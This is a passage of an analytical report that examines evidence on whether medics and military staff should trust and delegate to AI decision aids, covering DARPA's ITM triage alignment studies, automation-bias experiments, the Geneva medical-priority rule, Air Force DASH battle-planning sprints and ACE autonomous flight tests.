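An earlier journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. It appeared online in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on 28 October 2025. Like ITM, it concerns triage decisions that have no single right answer. It is unclear whether it covers the same 64 people, so the article and the slides can't be counted as two separate confirmations.

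The same caution applies to *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, a four-page conference paper by Summerville, Marti and colleagues (May 2025). Two of its authors, Summerville and Leung, also worked on the study that McVay presented. A team with no stake in ITM has yet to repeat the result.

### How a weak correlation fits with an 85% preference

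Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. For a correlation of 0.22, that share is about 5%. The other 95% of the variation in trust ratings comes from things such as the details of the cases, careless answers and how trusting each medic is in general.

Another way to see the size of the link is to pick two ratings at random and ask whether the better-aligned decision-maker also got the higher trust rating. If alignment had no effect, this would happen 50% of the time. With a correlation of 0.22 it happens about 57% of the time, and with the Phase 2 target of 0.5 about 67%. (These figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve.)

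It may seem strange that such a weak link can go with an 85% preference. Here are two invented medics who rate software on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Misaligned version | Aligned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting medic | 4 | 5 |
| Wary medic | 1 | 2 |

Both medics trust the aligned version more, so both would choose it in a forced choice. But the correlation across all four ratings is only 0.32, which accounts for 10% of the variation, because most of the variation is between the two medics. If McVay and colleagues calculated their correlations across everyone's ratings, similar differences between people could have lowered them. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that alignment matters little to each medic. The forced choice avoids this problem because each medic compares two versions directly.

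But the forced choice also has a problem, because medics can't reject both versions. The wary medic gives the aligned version only 2 out of 5 and would turn both down if that were allowed, but still picks the aligned one when asked which to delegate to. An 85% preference for the aligned version could come from people who would gladly use it or from people who would refuse both. Researchers could tell these groups apart by adding "neither" to the options, or by asking medics to choose between the software and making the decision themselves.

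Restoring the human comparison from DARPA's original design would also help. If medics chose an experienced colleague's decisions over the aligned version's 90% of the time, a commander would have good reason to send another medic instead, if one were available. If they chose the two about equally often, the case for delegation would be much stronger than it is now.

The 85% is also less precise than it looks. If it comes from the same 256 observations as the odds ratio, each of the 64 medics made four choices. If all the choices were independent, the plausible range would be about 81% to 89%. But one medic's choices are likely to resemble each other. In the extreme case, where each medic made the same choice all four times, the study would have only 64 independent data points and the range would be 76% to 94%. The result is well above chance either way, but it is less certain that the true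 rate is as high as 85%.

The odds ratio of 2.75 means that the odds of preference are multiplied by 2.75 for each extra unit of alignment. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an 85% preference has odds of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Starting from 85%, one unit less of alignment would lower the preference to about 67%, and one unit more would raise it to about 94%.

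How impressive this is depends on the unit of alignment, which is unclear from McVay and colleagues' slides. If a unit is the whole scale from no alignment to perfect alignment, the differences between real systems would usually have small effects. If it is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), ordinary differences matter a good deal.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on how well an agent's values match one's own, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions it can take. The aligned and baseline versions are the same software choosing from the same options, so they should differ mainly in values, and comparing them is a clean test of whether values affect trust. In the field, though, a medic has to choose between the software and their own or a colleague's judgement, which may be better or worse on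 any of the three factors. A preference for one version of the software over another doesn't help with that choice.

### Whether explanations add to trust

People who use such software would probably see explanations along with its decisions. Smith and colleagues tested the effect of explanations in a pilot study for ITM with 263 people who had no medical or triage training. They recruited 218 through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose lay people to see how trust forms without expertise.

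Each participant worked through four triage scenarios. In one, they could choose to treat a child who would have a better quality of life as a result. The participant then saw how an invented decision-maker had handled a similar case, with a different child and injury, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The alignment score was 1 if the decision-maker had made the same kind of choice as the participant, and 0 if it had made the opposite one. Some participants could read an explanation by pressing a button, some saw it automatically, and the rest got none.

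Agreement raised trust, with an odds ratio of 1.87 (p = .02). Smith and colleagues describe this as being 1.87 times as likely to have higher trust scores, which overstates the effect because an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of people said they trusted a decision-maker that disagreed with them, the odds would be 0.67. Multiplying by 1.87 gives odds of 1.25, or a probability of about 55%. That is an increase of 15 percentage points, which makes trust about 1.4 times as likely.

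Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations had the greatest effect when the participant and the decision-maker already agreed, and so reinforce trust without creating it. Their own figures don't support this. To test the claim, they included interaction terms, which measure whether the effect of agreement changes with the type of explanation. Neither term came close to significance (p = .89 and p = .36). Combining the published estimates gives the odds of a higher trust rating in each situation, relative to a decision-maker that disagreed and had its explanation behind a button:

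| Explanation | Decision-maker disagreed | Decision-maker agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behind a button | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| Shown automatically | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| None | 0.64 | 1.68 |

The type of explanation made little difference when the decision-maker agreed with the participant, but trust was noticeably lower without an explanation when it disagreed. If anything, explanations helped more in cases of disagreement, which is the reverse of the claim. This fits another of the study's hypotheses, that alignment reduces the need for explanations. But the pattern could easily be chance, and a larger study might show no difference or one in the other direction.

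The general claim that explanations increase trust is also weakly supported. Participants with no explanation gave lower ratings than those with a button, but the difference was not significant (p = .10) and applies only to cases of disagreement. Smith and colleagues still count it as support for their hypothesis. They acknowledge "no clear support" for the idea that agreement and explanations together produce the most trust, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

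The effect of agreement is better supported, though some of the published evidence for it looks stronger than it is. Smith and colleagues report correlations between agreement and trust of 0.15 for the Reddit group and 0.22 for the Mechanical Turk group, both with p below .001. Their p-values for the separate conditions match those one would get by treating each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people, which makes the sample look larger than it was. The effect of agreement still appears in the model behind the odds ratios, which corrects for repeated ratings by the same person.

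These correlations are similar in size to those for military medical staff, although the comparison is rough because the studies measured alignment differently. Lay people with no means of judging a triage decision seem to respond to agreement about as much as trained medics do. This suggests that the link may depend less on expertise than on a general tendency to trust those who choose as we would. If so, people would also tend to trust software that shares their mistakes.

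Smith and colleagues present the study as a pilot. They want to repeat it during realistic exercises with time pressure and scarce supplies, and to follow people who use aligned software repeatedly, including after it makes an error. The second experiment would be particularly useful because participants in every study so far have judged the decisions without seeing what happened to the casualties. A medic who has seen a patient die after the software made the decisions might care much less about whether those decisions reflect their values.

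### The British trials of October 2025

In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and DARPA ran the test with UK forces at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire, using ITM's methods and equipment. ParaData, an archive for Britain's airborne forces, lists 16 Medical Regiment among the participants.

Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes a trial in which researchers measured each participant's attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, using simulated mass-casualty events. The participants then reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities either matched their own or did not, and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate to them. They learned only afterwards that the medic was AI.

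The trials covered four attributes: merit focus (for example, whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first), affiliation focus, quality of life and quantity of life. The last two are essentially SoarTech's attributes, so the trials could provide the missing test for quality of life if the researchers settled their scoring method before analysing the answers.

The question Dstl describes, whether someone would trust a decision-maker enough to delegate to it, also improves on the forced choice because participants can answer "no". If 80% of participants would delegate to the aligned lead medic and 40% to the misaligned one, alignment would matter and most people would use the aligned software. If the figures were 20% and 5%, alignment would matter even more in relative terms, but most people would refuse to delegate even to the aligned medic.

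Dstl hasn't published such figures. Its March 2026 account gives no results, and Langford, writing in the *UK Defence Journal*, reports that analysis was still under way. *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*, in Pathfinder International, a magazine for people leaving the armed forces, mentions "early findings" that closer alignment could increase confidence in delegating, but gives no numbers or source for them. The wording is close to Dstl's description of what the trials set out to explore, so the magazine may have mistaken the hypothesis for a result.

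Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could one day guide other practitioners, so that they can triage and treat larger groups more quickly. But the trials, like the American study, used software that was either matched to the participant or deliberately mismatched. A more direct test of Dstl's idea would be to have junior medics judge software modelled on a respected senior medic whose priorities differed from their own.

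### When people know that it is software

Blinding makes these tests fairer, but in practice a medic with a tablet will know that software is making the decisions. Knowing this could make the medic much more or much less willing to delegate, and earlier findings conflict on which. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Bigman and Gray found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because machines lack feelings. They also cite a 2022 study in which Candrian and Scherer found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person. People saw the AI as less likely to act in its own interest because it seemed to have no intentions of its own.

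Neither of those studies used software matched to the participant's values, so alignment might reduce the aversion or make no difference. Researchers could find out with little extra work. The British participants learned after the exercise that the lead medic was AI, and the researchers could then have asked them the same question again. Suppose 70% of medics would delegate to an aligned decision-maker before learning that it was AI, and 30% afterwards. The blinded result would still show that its decisions were persuasive, but a commander planning to issue the software would need to know that only 30% of medics would delegate to it once they knew what it was.

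## Checking whether that trust is deserved

Medics in ITM's tests preferred software that decided as they would. A medic who is wrong about a casualty may therefore prefer software that makes the same mistake. Turek presents the alignment score as a route to "appropriate trust". DARPA wants AI that people are "willing to trust" and would "not be foolish" to trust, but the delegation tests measure only whether people are willing to trust it.

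Agreement between a person and a program can be good evidence that a decision is right, but only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a medic and a program can each tell whether a casualty is bleeding internally 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the program makes exactly the same mistakes as the medic, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. The medic can't tell from the tablet which kind of program it is running.

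ITM's software is supposed to copy people's values and not their medical mistakes, but recorded decisions can reflect both. A surgeon who leaves chest wounds until last may want to save the greatest number of people, or may underestimate how many patients survive them.

### Measuring reliance against correctness

To measure calibrated trust, researchers usually have a person answer first, then show the software's answer and let the person switch. Suppose a medic answers 100 questions with checkable answers and gets 70 right, while the software gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the software is right 20 times and the medic 10 times. The table shows what the medic might do in those 30 cases.

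| | Software is right | Software is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medic follows the software | 15 (justified reliance) | 6 (over-reliance) |
| Medic rejects the software | 5 (under-reliance) | 4 (justified rejection) |

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) uses two rates from such a table. The first is how often people who were initially wrong adopt correct advice, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The second is how often people who were initially right keep their answer when the advice is wrong, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. With perfect calibration, both would be 100%.

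The medic's final score is 79 out of 100 (60 + 15 + 4), up from 70. A medic who followed the software blindly would have scored 80, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

Neither rate covers the ten questions that both got wrong, because the medic has no disagreement to respond to. This is a serious gap for ITM, since software that resembles its user more closely may also share more of the user's mistakes. The table also only works for questions with right answers, so it can't be used for those that depend only on values.

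*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) objects that reliance is rarely a yes-or-no choice. A doctor may accept part of a recommendation, and a wrong diagnosis may still prompt a useful test. This is a fair criticism of the table as a measure of decision support, but it matters less for outright delegation, where the medic can't pick the useful parts of each answer.

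### Identifying aircraft with an unreliable adviser

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject such advice despite good evidence for it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

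Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, the person answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

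People with the least background in AI switched answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But these figures count switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how much each group relied on AI but not how often that reliance was mistaken. The 16% figure is also probably based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

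Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%.

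The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians'. The cadets did follow bad advice less often, and the difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice.

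The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the person switches answers. Their total of 516 cadet trials is close to the 524 expected if it includes every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × the 4/9 of conditions that had AI advice). In many of those rounds, the advice would have matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose correct first answer the AI confirmed would then count as rejecting correct advice.

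Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, so this adviser should have been no more reliable than the other. The cadets were responding to the description, which would have been good calibration if it were true. A commander who exaggerates how well the software has performed could mislead them in the same way.

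### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In an experiment closer to medical practice, Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and the sources it cited. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and the model wrong.

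The cited sources made a large difference. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, plausible evidence for a wrong answer seems dangerous, and ITM's software also gives reasons for its decisions.

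The published counts also imply that the physician's first answer and the model's answer were both wrong in 44 decisions, and none of those decisions ended with a correct answer.

Experience offers some protection against an AI's wrong suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%, while very experienced readers' accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. A soldier with little medical training, one of the users DARPA had in mind, would probably be more like the inexperienced readers.

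Explanations don't reliably stop people from following an AI's bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the system also showed a visual explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A medic who has to take off bloody gloves to override a tablet has a strong reason to leave its decision in place.

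### Advice in an emergency

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested advice under time pressure. They showed 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff 12 simulated trauma cases, and gave them limited time to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants had no AI support in some cases, a summary of the patient's information in others, and a summary with a recommendation in the rest. (The researchers scripted the "AI" so that they could control its mistakes.)

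Participants made more correct decisions with a summary and a recommendation than with no support, even though some recommendations were wrong. A summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions. But the difference between the two kinds of support wasn't significant either, so the study doesn't show that the recommendation caused the improvement. Some participants liked having a check on their decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

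Mastrianni and colleagues also discuss two earlier experiments on time pressure, neither of which used experts. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time were less likely to move away from a wrong one. In the other, people answered before they saw the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were more likely to stick with their own answer. Both results make sense if people in a hurry hold on to whichever answer came first. If so, a tablet that ranks casualties before the medic has looked at them would encourage over-reliance, and one that waits for the medic's own ranking would encourage under-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that the wider evidence on time pressure is mixed, so developers would have to test both orders on their own system.

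### How trust changes with experience

In practice, medics would see the software succeed and fail and could adjust their trust accordingly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how well people do this. In 7,200 trials, 240 people either accepted an AI's output or acted on their own in three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed in each task.

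People changed their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. Suppose a medic believes the software is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if it had got nine out of ten cases right. If it then gets only five of the next ten right, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of 70% (14 out of 20). A medic who adjusts half as much would still estimate 80%, and might keep delegating to it for too long.

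Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's actual accuracy was different. Good experiences with triage software could therefore lead someone to trust the same product too much in network defence.

People can also trust software without wanting to delegate to it fully. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 students an AI's answers to questions about videos. The students rated their trust and chose what they would do in a similar task. Over 392 trials, they chose to use the AI but verify its output 59% of the time, to reject it 29%, and to delegate fully 12%. Even when they gave the highest trust rating, they chose to verify in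 37 of 64 cases. ITM's forced choice between two versions of the software had no option to verify, and a busy medic may not have one either.

### What carries over to soldiers

The general patterns probably carry over. Military staff are likely to follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, and less skilled people will find it harder to tell the two apart. The exact rates are much less likely to carry over, because the West Point cadets were filling in a survey for a little course credit, and nobody could die if they misidentified an aircraft. Combat medics may be exhausted or frightened, and may know the casualties personally.

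The AI in the experiments also made errors unusually often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who see an AI fail in 12 of 40 cases have a reason to stay alert, but a medic whose software fails once in 200 cases may stop checking.

Most of these studies also let people reject each answer, which a medic who delegates outright can't do. A more relevant experiment would show medics the software's record on several kinds of casualty, ask which kinds they would delegate, and check whether they chose the kinds on which the software outperformed them.

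### Blame, loyalty and the medical-priority rule

Even if people trust the software exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, it may still follow unacceptable values. Two of the attributes in ITM's later tests, merit focus and affiliation focus, let blame and unit loyalty affect who is treated first. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention states that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook adds that nationality is not such a reason. A medic who treats a comrade's broken arm before an enemy soldier's severed artery breaks this rule, and software that copies the medic could break it in every similar case.

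Ethicists disagree about whether the rule is right. *Battlefield Triage* (Bobier and Hurst, 2024) describes a military physician who has time to stabilise only one of two soldiers, a compatriot and an enemy, who are in similar condition with gunshot wounds to the abdomen. Defenders of impartiality, such as Justin List, argue that people are morally equal and that only medical need and urgency should count. Michael Gross argues that soldiers owe special duties to their comrades, much as parents do to their children, and that this can justify treating a comrade first even if the enemy is more seriously wounded.

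Bobier and Hurst think both sides wrongly assume a blameless choice exists. They see the case as a moral tragedy in which any choice sacrifices something important, but argue that solidarity gives the physician a reason to choose the compatriot.

This thoughtful defence of loyalty as a tiebreaker gives little support to a high setting for affiliation focus. Breaking a tie means comparing the injuries first and considering loyalty only if they are equal. Software that simply picks the option closest to an affiliation target may choose the comrade even when the enemy is much worse off. An ethical argument for breaking ties by nationality also doesn't change Article 12, which makes no exception for ties. Loyalty might partly excuse a medic who makes a hard choice under fire, but it doesn't excuse a developer who writes the same preference into software months earlier.

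Military triage can also depend on military need. Some forces use reverse triage, which treats soldiers with minor wounds first so that they can return to the fight. Bobier and Hurst note that militaries have adopted such guidelines despite opposition from medical organisations, so a developer can't assume that existing practice follows the convention.

ITM's researchers can reasonably reply that measuring a tendency doesn't endorse it. People have these preferences whether or not anyone measures them, and measuring them could identify a medic who needs more training in the law. The software also doesn't have to copy what the researchers find. Hu and colleagues gave each attribute a high and a low target, and in *ALIGN* a user can switch targets by changing a single setting. A commander could therefore measure a surgeon's affiliation focus and set the software's to the minimum. DARPA (2022)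 also assigned ITM's policy teams to oversee the development of an "ethical operations process".

This answers the charge that ITM endorses favouritism, but the same control lets a commander strengthen a preference as well as weaken it. Software can also do better on the trust tests by making the wrong choice. In the study that McVay and colleagues present, medics trusted software more when its decisions were closer to their own. If a medic favours his own unit, software that does the same will tend to score higher and win more trust than software that obeys Article 12. A developer who tries to maximise delegation then has an incentive to copy the bias.

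### Values, accuracy and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* weighs an agent's values against its accuracy and its reach (the range of problems and actions open to it). This explains why it can make sense to delegate to software with somewhat different values, and why shared values alone are not enough to justify delegating.

To delegate every possible decision to an agent, a person must trust its estimates completely, even if its values are identical to their own. If the person learns that the agent expects a result of at least a given amount, they must come to expect at least that amount too. If the values may differ, any difference must be very small, because some decision will probably expose it. A good match on four attributes falls far short of these requirements.

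Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. The person estimates the losses from their own mistakes and from the agent's, judging both by the person's own values, and delegates if the agent's losses are smaller. Suppose a medic expects to make 100 decisions, of which 70 depend on medical facts and 30 on values, and every bad choice causes the same loss.

| Who decides | Factual mistakes | Choices against the medic's values | Total |
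| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice medic | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Experienced medic | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Accurate software, imperfect match | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Software that copies the novice exactly | 28 | 0 | 28 |

The novice should delegate to the accurate software, even though it departs from the novice's values in six cases, but the experienced medic should not. The copy would have the highest alignment score, but it offers the novice no improvement.

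A decision-maker's reach, meaning the options available to it, can change whether it makes sense to delegate. In one of the paper's examples, two people have the same beliefs and values, but one can choose among three gambles and the other among five. The two extra gambles can't lose, so it is better to delegate to the second person. Similarly, triage software connected to other units might have information that a helicopter has a free place. But reach can also be a reason not to delegate to software. ITM's systems choose from a list of actions, while a medic can think of something that isn't on the list, such as asking a bystander to press on a wound.

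This approach has an important limit for military use because its only standard is the values of the person who delegates. If that person wants to favour their own unit, software that does so counts as better. The law must therefore rule out some choices before anyone compares expected losses.

### Checks before delegation

**Seeded errors.** Evaluators can mix known wrong decisions with correct ones, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and report how often medics catch the errors and how often they reject good decisions. The wrong decisions should come with fluent reasons and plausible sources, since errors presented this way seem to be the hardest to resist. Evaluators should also vary the error rate. If the software is right 95% of the time in one session and 70% in the next, medics with calibrated trust will delegate less in the second.

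A short test with many errors will probably make people more careful than they would be in the field. Spreading a few errors over months of routine training would be more realistic, but evaluators would have to wait longer for a precise estimate. If medics catch seven out of ten errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The exercise could also help the medics, since *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists training, along with design and processes, among the ways to reduce automation bias.

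**Shared mistakes.** Tests with ordinary seeded errors may miss mistakes that the software and medics share, because medics are unlikely to object to a mistake they would make themselves. Evaluators could search hospital records for injuries that medics often underestimate and test the software on those. They could also vary alignment and accuracy separately, by showing medics one version of the software that matches their priorities but gets the facts wrong and another that has different priorities but gets the facts right. If medics who can see the true outcomes still prefer the first version on purely factual questions, they are giving more weight to the software's similarity to them than to its competence.

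**Limits on attributes.** Developers could fix merit focus and affiliation focus at their lowest settings wherever the medical-priority rule applies, so that neither a medic nor a commander can raise them. This might not be enough, because a language model may be biased regardless of these settings and could infer a casualty's side from a name or a rifle. Evaluators can test for this by swapping the names, uniforms and units of two casualties with different injuries and comparing whom the software prioritizes before and after the swap. If the software follows the rule, it will prioritize the casualty with the more urgent injury both times.

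## Testing performance, speed and robustness before use

Swapping two casualties' uniforms tests the software for one kind of bias. Before anyone relies on it, evaluators can also check whether it assesses injuries correctly, whether people could carry out its plans, how long it takes to decide, and how it handles missing or false information.

### Scoring triage against a protocol

Triage is well suited to this because written protocols already exist. Under START, a common one, a casualty who can walk is tagged "minimal". One who doesn't breathe even after the medic opens the airway is "expectant", or not expected to survive. A casualty is "immediate" if they breathe only once the airway is open, take more than 30 breaths a minute, have no pulse at the wrist or can't follow simple commands. Everyone else is "delayed". These rules are definite enough for ordinary code to apply, so evaluators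 can compute the right tag for each casualty and measure how often the software assigns it.

Veenhuis and colleagues tested a language model's triage on simulated casualties. They took 1,000 casualties from a set of more than 10,000 based on army data on soldiers and their injuries, and ran them through Pulse, a program that simulates how the body responds to injury. After 15 simulated minutes, each casualty received a tag and treatment under START and two other protocols, and the simulation ran for another 45 minutes. The language model was given a written description of each casualty at the 15-minute mark. Its tags were closest to the correct ones under START when its instructions included worked examples. Under the other two protocols, it mistook "delayed" casualties for "immediate" ones, which Veenhuis and colleagues think may be because the examples included too few delayed casualties.

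The direction of a triage program's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose that, of 100 casualties, 20 are immediate, 30 delayed and 50 minimal. One program tags ten delayed casualties as immediate, and another tags ten immediate casualties as delayed. Both are 90% accurate, but the first lengthens the queue for urgent care from 20 people to 30, while the second leaves half of the most urgent casualties waiting. Evaluators should therefore report errors separately for each tag.

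Matching a protocol also doesn't guarantee saving lives, because every protocol simplifies. The extra 45 minutes of simulation let researchers compare tags with survival, and Veenhuis and colleagues name survivability as a second standard. However, the results they report concern the tags, and the accuracy of simulated survival depends on how well the simulation models physiology.

Ordinary code can already apply START, so the test mostly shows how well a language model can extract facts from a description. The descriptions were simple, and Veenhuis and colleagues left more varied ones to future work. A medic's notes might have abbreviations, gaps and a pulse reading that is ten minutes old. A developer could use the model only to extract the facts and have code apply the protocol, which would remove one source of error.

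### Planning against the clock

The US Air Force has tested software on a different task, planning an air battle, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The service divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each 2025 sprint focused on one. Software teams had two weeks to build a tool and often sat beside the battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

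In the first sprint, battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force claimed that the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Some of that gain could have come from practice, because the crews used the prototypes second. Having half of the crews start with the prototypes would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the software.

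The next two sprints produced more detailed figures. The table combines official accounts with remarks by Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the series.

| | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Choose a weapon for a known target | Plan a whole sequence of actions |
| People alone | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
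| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Workable plans, people | No figure, but error rates similar to the software's | 48% |
| Workable plans, software | About 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

The reported speed gains for DASH 2 vary widely. A drop from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares plans per second and reports a 400-fold improvement. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gives "sixteen-fold" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. These figures probably cover different parts of the process.

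A commander has to wait until somebody has checked the plan. If a check takes 30 seconds, reviewing ten plans takes five minutes, and the software's speed advantage over the human staff shrinks from 400-fold to about threefold, which is still useful. Checking is also harder when the software produces many options. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can read that many, so evaluators should mainly score the few options that the software ranks highest.

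The mistakes in DASH 2 were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude cites a plan that relied on an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. A hurried reviewer could easily miss this. If 70 of 100 plans are workable and the reviewer catches 18 of the 30 bad ones, 12 of the 82 plans that go forward, about one in seven, will fail. Claude said that two weeks had been too short to build in checks, and that a person would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

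DASH 3 looks like a large improvement. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the 97% figure and quotes Ohlund as saying that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with the subtle errors of the earlier tests. But none of the sprints fully simulated weather. People introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the 97% figure doesn't show that anyone had fixed the infrared mistake.

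It also compares the best tool with typical people. The best of several tools will look good partly by luck. If seven tools each produce workable plans 85% of the time and evaluators judge 30 plans from each, the top score will average about 93%. To measure the winner's true success rate, evaluators would have to test it again on new scenarios.

The human figure of 48% may also be unusually low because the sprints included weapons and sensors from other services. One battle manager at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to use them fully. Staff who struggle with unfamiliar equipment are a weak standard for judging software that has the equipment's details in its data. One lieutenant at DASH 3 described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions", a good starting point that still needed work.

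In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools, one to identify what was out there, one to match it with available weapons and other capabilities, and one to draw up plans. A captain quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now finish five or six in that time. The data was still being analyzed. Linking tools compounds their errors. If each tool is right 95% of the time and a mistake at any stage spoils the plan, only about 86% of the plans will be sound. Testing the three tools separately would not reveal this combined error rate.

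### From the simulator to a crewed aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme trained software to fly dogfights, where it is fairly easy to see who is winning and whether the aircraft stays safe. In August 2020, one of its programs beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, software flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board who could take over. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems, but some differences from the simulated results. The team saved a year or more by skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft. That was reasonable with a safety pilot on board, but it would be much riskier without one.

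The first flights used simulated opponents. In 2023, the X-62A flew against real F-16s with pilots aboard, starting with defensive manoeuvres and then moving to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the software during the dogfights.

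Later Air Force work on the same aircraft has gone further. In a 2025 project described by Aerospace America, researchers trained software to dodge missiles in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions, then tested it in flight. Varying the conditions makes the software less likely to rely on quirks of one simulator. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the sensor pod, reports that the X-62A carried out 27 interceptions over eight flights in 2026, using a real infrared sensor to follow a live T-38 jet. Data from a real sensor contain noise and gaps that a simulator may leave out.

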